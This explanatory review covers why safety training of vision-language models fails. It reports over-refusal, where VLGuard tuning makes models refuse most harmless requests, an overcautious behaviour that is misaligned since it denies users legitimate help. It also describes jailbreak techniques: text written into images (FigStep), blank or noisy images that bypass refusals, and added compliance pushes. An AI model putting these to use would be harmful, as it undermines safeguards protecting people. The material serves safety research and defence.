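# How safety and preference training fails in vision-language models

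## How vision-language models are trained to be helpful and safe

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs, solve problems from a diagram or operate a computer from screenshots. Developers usually build a VLM from a language model, called the backbone, that already follows instructions and declines harmful requests. They attach a component that processes images and train the combination further. Much of what the VLM has learned about helping and refusing comes from methods made for text, and the failures in the later sections arise when those methods are applied to a model that also takes images.

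### From pixels to tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which is a convenient example. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, came out the same year and is the test model in several later cases. Both are far weaker than current systems, but their layout is simple and public.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Images must also be turned into vectors before the model can use them. LLaVA-1.5 takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, CLIP, which had already learned to match images with captions, divides the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector per patch, or 576 in all (*Imp*, 2024). Each of these vectors holds 1,024 numbers, but the language model, or backbone, in the smaller version of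 LLaVA-1.5 uses vectors of 4,096 (*OnceSelect*, 2026). A projector converts the image vectors to the size the backbone uses. The first LLaVA used a single matrix as its projector. Liu, Li and colleagues replaced it with a small two-layer network and got better results (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The projected vectors join the embeddings of the user's words in one sequence, from which the backbone generates an answer token by token.

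The projected vectors have the same number of dimensions as word embeddings, but they need not match any word's embedding. A backbone that learned to refuse from text alone was not trained on such vectors, so whether it also refuses when given them has to be tested.

Newer models connect the vision encoder and the language backbone more tightly. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, a merger compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that features from three levels of the vision encoder also enter the first three layers of the backbone. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes LLaVA as "late fusion" and Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion", and reserves "early fusion" for models in which a single network handles all kinds of input from the first training step. Findings about adding images to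 a finished text model apply most directly to late fusion, since early-fusion models never go through a text-only stage.

### The stages of training

Training begins without images. The language model backbone first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then goes through safety training, also on text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for this second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, then annotators rank alternative answers. A reward model learns from those rankings to score answers, and the language model is trained to earn high scores. Both pretraining and safety training change the backbone's weights. The vision encoder is pretrained separately and is not yet attached.

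Image-text alignment connects the vision encoder to the language backbone. Developers freeze the weights of both (hold them fixed) and train only the projector. LLaVA trained on 595,000 image-caption pairs at this stage, learning to reproduce the caption when asked for a brief description. Qwen3-VL uses about 67 billion tokens and also trains only its projector, called the merger. Because the backbone does not change during this stage, it responds to text-only prompts as it did before.

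The last stage of training is visual instruction tuning, which is supervised training on questions and answers about images. In LLaVA, this stage updates both the projector and the language-model backbone, while the vision encoder stays frozen. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. The examples include 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning problems, and none of these categories is for refusals. LLaVA-1.5 uses 665,000 examples, many of them from academic question-answering datasets. This stage therefore changes the weights that carry the refusals, using data meant to teach something else. The next section covers the consequences and VLGuard, a dataset made to repair them.

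Practice has since become less uniform. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes updating all parameters during instruction tuning as the general recipe. Qwen3-VL's developers unfreeze all parameters right after alignment, then train on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data before instruction tuning. An and colleagues note that the preceding model, Qwen2-VL, had its vision encoder frozen again for chat tuning. Researchers who adapt a finished model often train only the backbone, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Read Before You Use* (2026) does this with Qwen3-VL, keeping the vision encoder and merger frozen.

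Preference tuning usually comes next. The model trains on pairs of answers, with one labeled as better, either directly or through a reward model. For VLMs, the pairs commonly target hallucination, meaning statements about the image that the image does not support. Other datasets, such as SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, contrast safe answers with unsafe ones. Researchers again often use LoRA, and they measure how far training has moved the model by comparing it with the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.

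Safety fine-tuning shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests and ordinary answers. It uses the same loss as instruction tuning, so developers can keep the same parts of the model frozen. Not every developer runs these last two stages separately or in this order. After its supervised stage, Qwen3-VL is trained to imitate a stronger model, which is called distillation, and then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, instruction following and agreement with human preferences. The distillation uses only text, but the developers report better reasoning on tasks with images too. Text training of a backbone can therefore carry over to images, though refusals and preferences may not carry over as well as reasoning does.

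### Direct preference optimization

Several of the later cases turn on direct preference optimization (DPO), so its loss function is worth deriving. The starting point is an assumption about where preference labels come from. In the Bradley-Terry model, every answer $y$ to an input $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

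$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates $r$ with a reward model. It then trains the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that second problem:

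$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference probabilities and tilts them toward answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

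and the last term is the same for both answers to a given input. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model. No separate reward model is necessary.

For a VLM the input consists of an image $m$ and a question $q$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write the loss for one preference pair as

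$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.

This example uses $\beta=0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues use, and invented log-probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a large negative number. The reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. At the start of training, both ratios are one, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the log-probabilities are −38 and −47. The preferred answer has gained 2, for an implicit reward of 0.2, and the rejected answer has lost 5, for a reward of −0.5. The margin is 0.7, $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.668, and the loss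 has dropped to 0.403. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward orders it, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.332 and further updates on it are weaker.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards. If the log-probabilities had moved to −43 and −52, the rewards would be −0.3 and −1.0 and the loss would again be 0.403, even though the preferred answer would now be about twenty times less probable than before training. The margin also doesn't show how the model produced it. A model might widen the margin using only the wording of the question and the answers, ignoring $m$ even though it appears in the formula. A later section covers tests of whether this happens.

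### What the experiments count

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Many studies allow several attempts at each request and count it as a success if any attempt works, so success rates are comparable only when they are based on the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each independent attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p=0.01$, this rises from 1% at one attempt to about 60% at ninety.

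Refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. It need not add up to 100% with the attack success rate, since an answer may neither refuse nor contain anything harmful. On harmless requests, the refusal rate measures over-refusal. Hallucination rate is usually the share of answers that contain at least one statement the image does not support, though some benchmarks also count hallucinated objects individually.

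Six benchmarks recur in the literature on these failures:

- FigStep puts a harmful request into the image as written text.
- MM-SafetyBench accompanies harmful questions with images related to them.
- SIUO, from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), combines an image and a text that are each harmless alone but call for an unsafe answer together.
- MOSSBench, from *MOSSBench* (2024), measures over-refusal with 300 harmless image-text pairs. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists its three categories as exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation.
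- XSTest, from *XSTest* (2023), does the same for text, with safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The paper traces the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.
- MMHalBench asks questions about images; GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six and marks hallucinations.

### How automatic judging miscounts

Experiments produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers usually use software to identify the harmful ones. Keyword matching takes the least computation. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a version that counts an attack as successful when the answer has at least ten characters, is not an error or block message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This method can misclassify an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, or a refusal in unusual words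 as a successful attack.

Errors in keyword matching can account for nearly all of an attack's reported success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on three text-only models with 50 harmful requests each. When the requests were translated into languages with little training data, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 answers as successes, or 96.0%. A judge model, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, counted 4, or 2.7%. The researchers read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help with the harmful request.

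Judge models do better, but how much better depends on the answers they grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic evaluators with human labels. On a set of 400 answers that included plain refusals, the best evaluator agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. On a second set, which left out refusals and kept the ambiguous cases, the widely used evaluator JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but human annotators agreed with only 64.7% of its verdicts that an attack had succeeded. Its accuracy was high because most of the attacks in that set failed, but an attack success rate calculated from its verdicts would be too high.

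*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found from 6,642 human labels that judges performed on average only slightly better than chance once attacks and unfamiliar models had changed the style of the answers. Mu's figures are more favorable, probably in part because the annotators in the 2026 study labeled only answers that one automatic judge had already called harmful, which excluded refusals that were easy to recognize. Judges' errors still matter for attacks that sample many answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, because this also selects answers the judge wrongly scored high. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark, had already found that older evaluators overstated how well attacks worked. It explained that attacks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the answer complies in tone but contains little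 of use.

All of this evidence comes from text. When a prompt includes an image, the judge may need to see it to tell whether an answer is harmful. With or without images, a high success rate based on keyword matching alone is weak evidence. A difference between two conditions scored by the same judge is stronger evidence, provided the change in conditions does not also alter the style of the answers.

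### What the model responds to

Even a perfect judge of answers could not determine why a model refused. The model may have recognized a danger in the picture or reacted to an alarming word in the question, and both refusals score the same. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing eleven VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,181 scenarios. Each model answered normally, reported in a separate query which evidence in the text and image was relevant to safety, and then answered versions in which that evidence had been changed.

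The models chose the right level of caution in 27.6% to 52.8% of scenarios. They also identified the right source of risk and gave at least partly correct evidence in only 6.1% to 29.3%. A model may come up with its stated reason after it has chosen, so the altered versions are a better test. Where the alteration removed the danger, the models treated the original as unsafe and the new version as safe in 30.4% to 58.4% of pairs. An automated judge graded the answers using reference notes on each scenario, without access to the image. In a check of 200 records, it agreed with people on 92.5% of the safety decisions.

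Developers face the same problem in ordinary training data. The Qwen3-VL team discarded every visual mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve without the picture, since such problems can reward a model for ignoring the picture. Safety and preference data can also let a model rely on shortcuts, such as a telltale word in the question, the style of the better answer, or the mere presence of an image. The following cases are therefore about which part of the input each kind of training has taught the model to respond to.

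## Teaching a language model to see weakens its refusals

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured how visual instruction tuning affects refusals. They gave the same text, without images, to a backbone language model and to the VLM built from it, so any difference in the answers must come from the training.

### The same text before and after visual training

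Zong and colleagues tested three vision-language models from 2023: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, built on the chat models Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful requests were the 500 instructions in AdvBench and the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest. They used XSTest's 250 safe questions to measure over-refusal. They ran each AdvBench request as written and again with a short added instruction that pushes the model to agree, and used keyword matching to tell answers from refusals.

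Share of requests answered (%):

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added push | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 74.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.50 | 75.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 | 68.40 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.50 | 88.80 |

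Every VLM tested answered more harmful requests than its backbone, the language model it was built on. On plain AdvBench requests, the increase was small in absolute terms for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered about 32 of 500, compared with about 16 for its backbone. MiniGPT-v2 answered nearly a fifth of the same requests, while its backbone, Llama-2-7B-Chat, refused all of them.

The last column shows that the VLMs also answered more of the harmless questions, which complicates the usual description of this as forgetting. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose 17.0 points on unsafe questions and 17.2 on safe ones, so the gap between the two barely changed. For the other two models, the gap widened. By this rough measure, the VLMs could still tell the two kinds of question apart about as well as their backbones could, but were more likely to answer both.

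The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Zong and colleagues rescored the answers with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. With this classifier, the loss still appeared for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attack success rose from 2.50% to 6.92% on AdvBench and from 1.5% to 11.0% on XSTest. For the 13B model, the loss on plain requests almost disappeared (0.19% to 0.38% on AdvBench, and 1.0% before and after on XSTest), although a clear difference remained under the added push. The researchers preferred keyword matching because Llama-Guard had passed some harmful answers, including a fake product review. Their objection is fair, but the evidence for a loss on plain requests in the 13B model is still weak.

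An independent replication, *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), used human labels instead. It compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with the language models they were built on. Its 40 questions on prohibited subjects and four jailbreak prompts (text designed to get around safety training) came from an earlier study of ChatGPT. The researchers themselves labeled each of the 1,800 answers as a refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable. Several of them labeled the same 100 answers, and their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

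All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna with the jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. The other two pairs showed lower levels of harm. But the VLMs always received an image, either a related photograph or a plain white one. Even a white image adds visual tokens to the input, so this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of attaching an image. The replication extends the finding to other architectures and removes the keyword problem, but only Zong and colleagues' design isolates the effect of training.

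### Harmful training data explain part of the loss

One possible cause is that the visual training data contained harmful answers. The classifier Llama-Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set, fewer than four in every 10,000. They included sexual material, insults to religions, and jailbreak prompts. Other language models wrote much of the training set, and Zong and colleagues expect that Llama-Guard missed some harmful examples.

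Retraining LLaVA without the flagged examples lowered its rate on XSTest's unsafe questions, but neither the 7B nor the 13B model returned to the level of its Vicuna backbone. The 7B model's rate fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, undoing 4 of the 17 points it had gained over Vicuna. The 13B model reversed a larger share of its increase, falling from 10.0% to 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for its backbone.

On the original data, LoRA weakened refusals more than full tuning did, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 10.62% of AdvBench requests after LoRA and 6.45% after full tuning. With the flagged examples removed, the rates were 5.96% and 5.77%. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so picked up more from the few harmful examples.

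Llama-Guard's scores support that account of LoRA, whose AdvBench rate fell from 12.40% to 8.80% after cleaning. But they do not show that cleaning helped the fully tuned 7B model, whose rate rose from 6.92% to 9.42%. The study gives one figure per setting and does not measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested more strongly whether harmful data are needed to weaken refusals. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and LLaVA's training sets, screened the questions and answers with a newer version of Llama-Guard, and removed images that a separate detector marked as explicit. Training on the remaining data gradually raised the average attack success rate on two text-only benchmarks from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most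 of the increase came from WildJailbreak, whose requests use adversarial wording; on SorryBench, the other benchmark, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The filters may have missed some harmful examples, but a few such examples are unlikely to be the main cause of so large an increase.

Lee and colleagues also found that refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% before visual training to 19.6% after it. The 68.0% is hard to reconcile with the results of Zong and colleagues, who found that the same backbone answered 68.4% of these questions and so refused only 31.6%. Both studies used keyword matching. Both found that refusals fell, but the size of the drop may depend on details of the set-up such as the system prompt.

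To locate the change, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the backbone and the VLM and compared their activations layer by layer. Earlier work on text models had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusing malicious requests. In those layers, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, fell to about 0.5. Similarity fell even further in later layers, so the drop alone does not single out layers 6 to 14. The researchers got better evidence by freezing these layers during visual training, which helped the model keep more of its text refusals. Freezing other layers helped less, including layers 15 to 31, which had changed most.

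Refusals may be easy to disturb because so little of the network produces them. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten recent VLMs for neurons that make the models refuse harmful text. They found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons. Setting these neurons to their usual values for harmless input lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points. This fits the idea that training unrelated to safety can weaken refusals by accident, though Li and colleagues did not track the neurons during visual training.

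### How VLGuard repaired the refusals

Since cleaning the data was not enough, Zong and colleagues built a set of refusals with images, called VLGuard. They took 2,000 training images from five existing collections: 900 photographs labeled as private or public, 500 hateful-meme images, 100 political memes, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and 200 misleading advertisements. GPT-4 with vision then wrote the text in three steps:

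1. It decided whether the image was harmful.
2. For a harmful image, it chose a category, wrote one instruction about the image, and wrote a refusal with an explanation.
3. For a safe image, it wrote a harmless question with an answer, and a harmful instruction with a refusal.

The paper's text lists 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones, but its table reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because its counts for the harm categories add up to 1,023. The table's numbers give 2,977 instruction-response pairs. The harm categories cover privacy, risky behavior, deception and discrimination.

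Pairing each safe image with both kinds of instruction makes the model use the words, because it can't decide from the picture alone. The later section on safety training that learns the first word of a question covers the accidental cues in those words.

Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. In mixed tuning, they added it to the original visual instruction data, where it made up about 0.3% of LLaVA's set, and retrained the VLM from the backbone. In post-hoc tuning, they trained a finished VLM on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from its original data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc tuning took less than an hour on two A100 processors.

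Share of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered (%), by the data used to repair it:

| Version | AdvBench | AdvBench with added push | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe | FigStep | Harmful instruction, safe image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 | 90.40 | 87.46 | 72.62 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 10.58 | 4.00 | 82.40 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Post-hoc | 0.00 | 13.08 | 6.00 | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
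| VLGuard without ordinary data | – | – | 0.00 | 41.60 | – | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Text-only safety data | 0.00 | 8.90 | – | – | 87.00 | 85.13 | 56.57 |

The two columns on the right come from VLGuard's own test set of 1,000 images. Both methods reduced harmful answers on that set to below 1%, and FigStep, an attack that writes the request into the image, stopped working. On every text test in the table, the repaired VLM refused more harmful requests than Vicuna-7B had, yet it answered more harmless requests (80.8% or 82.4%, against Vicuna's 74.0%).

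The repaired models also remained helpful. The average score over two text benchmarks and two image benchmarks was 55.2 for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and 56.5 after mixed tuning. Three people also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the repaired 7B models' answers about half the time on harmless requests and at least 93% of the time on harmful ones, but the comparison covered only 30 examples of each kind.

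The last two rows of the table show that the repair also needed ordinary examples. Without them, VLGuard made the model refuse 58.4% of XSTest's safe questions. The model's average on the image benchmarks stayed at about 61.5, so a developer who checked only capability scores would have missed the problem. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples removed most of these refusals, and text-only examples worked as well as LLaVA's own. Text-only safety data, however, did not produce refusals with images. A model tuned on an existing text-only safety set refused every plain AdvBench request but still answered 85% of the harmful instructions that came with a safe picture.

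In 2024 the problem looked solved. The loss of refusals had a plausible cause, and the remedy was a small public dataset that took little compute to train on. It worked on three VLMs with two training methods, and it carried over to a kind of harm missing from the training data. A model tuned on 500 images refused all the privacy cases in the harmful-image test, even though none of those 500 images concerned privacy.

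The original results warranted caution. VLGuard's test images come from the same collections as its training images, and the same model wrote the instructions for both. A VLM that succeeded on an unseen category may have learned a general idea of harm or some other feature that all the refused examples share. The text requests were also mostly blunt.

### Where the repair fell short

Lee and colleagues tried VLGuard on their own VLM and tested it with less blunt requests. Mixed tuning cut attack success on three image benchmarks from 96.2% to 3.1%. On the text-only benchmarks, it lowered the rate only from 54.4% to 44.8%, still more than four times the backbone's 10.4%. The tuning made the model refuse when an image was present, but it restored little of the text-only refusal that visual training had weakened.

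Tuning on VLGuard after visual training brought both rates down to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe questions. Lee and colleagues used VLGuard alone at this stage, so the result fits Zong and colleagues' warning about leaving out ordinary examples. Average accuracy on three image benchmarks also fell, from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of that drop came from MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%.

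As an alternative, Lee and colleagues merged two finished models by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the VLM tuned on VLGuard and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is one with extra training on conversations about images. With $\alpha=0.4$, the merged model was about as safe as $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and kept most of the abilities of $\theta_{\text{chat}}$. The method requires no further training once both models exist. However, the researchers chose $\alpha$ using a score that combines attack success with accuracy on image benchmarks but omits over-refusal, which was the main fault of $\theta_{\text{safe}}$.

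### Current open models

Recent open VLMs refuse most harmful requests in plain text. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 472 such requests without an image, and eight refused more than 90%. Refusal rates ranged from 79.2% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both are among the four models that their developers released as natively multimodal. The other six, which attach a vision encoder to an existing language model, fell in between. Building a model for images from the start therefore doesn't guarantee stronger refusals in text.

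These rates do not show whether visual training still weakens refusals, because Li and colleagues did not test the backbones. As *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes, most modern VLMs already include some safety tuning, which could restore refusals lost in earlier stages of training. The requests were also direct, whereas Lee and colleagues found the largest loss on adversarially worded requests. A firm answer would require repeating Zong and colleagues' comparison with a current VLM and its own backbone.

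The closest recent evidence comes from audio models. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three of them further on harmless recordings while keeping the audio encoder frozen. With randomly chosen recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate on a spoken version of AdvBench rose from 0.19% to between 5% and 12%. Kimi-Audio's rate varied erratically with the amount of data used, from slightly below its starting point of 4.62% to 32.69%. When the researchers chose the quarter of the recordings whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests, Kimi-Audio's rate reached 87.12%. After training, harmful content was still detectable inside the models, but the late layers that produce refusals had weakened, which matches the pattern in LLaVA's XSTest answers.

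Tuning newer models on VLGuard can make them refuse harmless requests. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on it, and refusals of MOSSBench's requests, which look risky but are harmless, rose from 27.0% to 98.3%. The model had little safety to gain because it already refused most harmful requests. Its average safety score on three jailbreak tests rose from 90.6 to 96.9, and its score on SIUO, where the danger lies in the combination of image and text, rose by half a point. VLGuard also adds little where the danger is less obvious. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tried it and two other safety datasets on everyday hazards and found limited gains, which the paper attributes to the datasets' focus on overtly harmful or illegal cases.

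Safety tuning does not have to make a model refuse so many harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a different mixture of safety data raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals on MOSSBench from 15.3% to 24.7%. VLGuard had raised them from 21% to 95% for the model's Thinking version.

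## Attaching an image weakens refusals in early open models

An image can weaken a model's refusals even when the model's weights stay the same. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* by giving VLMs the same harmful text several times and changing only what came with it. They tested two open models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, in both sizes, and ShareGPT4V, which has the same vision encoder and a Vicuna backbone. A later section covers newer models that an image makes more likely to refuse.

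### One request, five kinds of input

The main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture. The text states the request in full, so a model can answer without using the picture. Liu and colleagues presented the requests in five ways: with the original picture, with a blank image, with the picture obscured by random noise, with a written caption in place of the picture, and as text alone. They also added everyday photographs to 330 jailbreak prompts from websites, forums and public datasets, and repeated the test on those. A text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged the answers.

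Share of requests answered unsafely (%):

| Model and test set | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Caption instead | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak prompts | 21.52 | 23.94 | 25.76 | 4.85 | 12.73 |
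| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreak prompts | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 | 8.33 | 10.23 |

On VLSafe, a blank image did nearly as much damage to the 7B model's refusals as a real photograph, and slightly more to the 13B model's. A caption gives a model roughly the same information as the picture, yet with captions the 7B model answered only 5.52% of the requests unsafely. So the content of these harmless pictures mattered little, and the presence of an image mattered a great deal. (A later section applies the caption test to reasoning models.)

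Judge errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points, especially since the harm is all in the text and the judge did not need to see the image. Some of the effect could come from the added length of the input. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens for an image, far more than the number of words in a caption, and none of the five conditions adds an equally long stretch of irrelevant text to control for this.

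The effect was much weaker on the jailbreak prompts, where the original image raised the unsafe rate by about nine points for each of the three models. The 7B model refused most of these prompts without an image, so its unsafe rate had room to rise further. Oddly, once an image was present, plain harmful requests got through about three times as often as the jailbreak prompts. The image's effect on refusals evidently depends on the accompanying text.

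Judging by these numbers, attaching an image probably weakened LLaVA-1.5's refusals more than visual training did. In Zong and colleagues' tests, visual training added only about three points to the 7B model's rate on plain text requests. The comparison is loose because their requests came from a different set.

Liu and colleagues credit two papers from March 2024 with reporting the blank-image effect earlier. One is *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, a test set used in later studies. Researchers had also shown in 2023 that images optimized against a particular model could make it answer harmful requests.

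### How an image shifts the activations

To see what the image changed inside the models, Liu and colleagues recorded the top layer's activations at the last input token. The model produces the first word of its answer from these activations, so they should reflect both how it has interpreted the request and how it is about to respond. Each input yields thousands of numbers, which they reduced to two with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

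In the resulting plots, text-only requests formed one group, with or without a caption, and requests with an image formed another, even when the image was blank. This change in activations when an image is added to the same text is the representation shift. Liu and colleagues argue that the backbone learned to refuse from activations in the text group, and that its refusals don't carry over to the region where the image moves the activations.

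The plots alone are weak evidence for this. Any model that can use images has to represent that an image is present, so the two groups would differ even if the difference had nothing to do with refusing. A better test is to undo the shift and see whether the refusals come back.

### Moving the activations back

Liu and colleagues' method for undoing the shift is called Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation, or CMRM. It edits activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Let $h(q,m)$ be the activation for a request $q$ with an image $m$, let $h(q)$ be the activation for the text alone, and let $m_0$ be a blank image. The method assumes that

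$$h(q,m)=h^*(q,m)+\alpha\,\big[h(q,m_0)-h(q)\big]$$

Here $h^*$ is the activation the model would have if it took in the picture's content without being shifted. The bracket is the shift that a blank image causes, and $\alpha$ says how much of it is present. Solving for $h^*$ gives the correction:

$$h^*(q,m)=h(q,m)+\alpha\,\big[h(q)-h(q,m_0)\big]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each activation has only two numbers. The text alone gives (2, 1), the text with a blank image gives (5, 1), and the text with a photograph gives (5.5, 3). The blank image adds 3 to the first number, so with $\alpha=1$ the correction subtracts 3 from the first number in the photograph case, leaving (2.5, 3). This brings the first number close to its text-only value and keeps the photograph's effect on the second.

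The paper gives two contradictory formulas for this correction. One adds the vector $h(q)-h(q,m_0)$, as above. The other, given as the step the method performs, subtracts it, which would move the example activation to (8.5, 3), further from the text-only state. Both formulas remain in the conference version that Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) published the following July. The subtraction is almost certainly a misprint, because the additive formula follows from the first equation and matches the stated aim.

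CMRM comes in two versions. The sample-level version computes the shift for each request, which takes extra computation. The dataset-level version uses the first principal component of the shifts from many requests as a fixed direction. Both edit the last token's activation in every layer.

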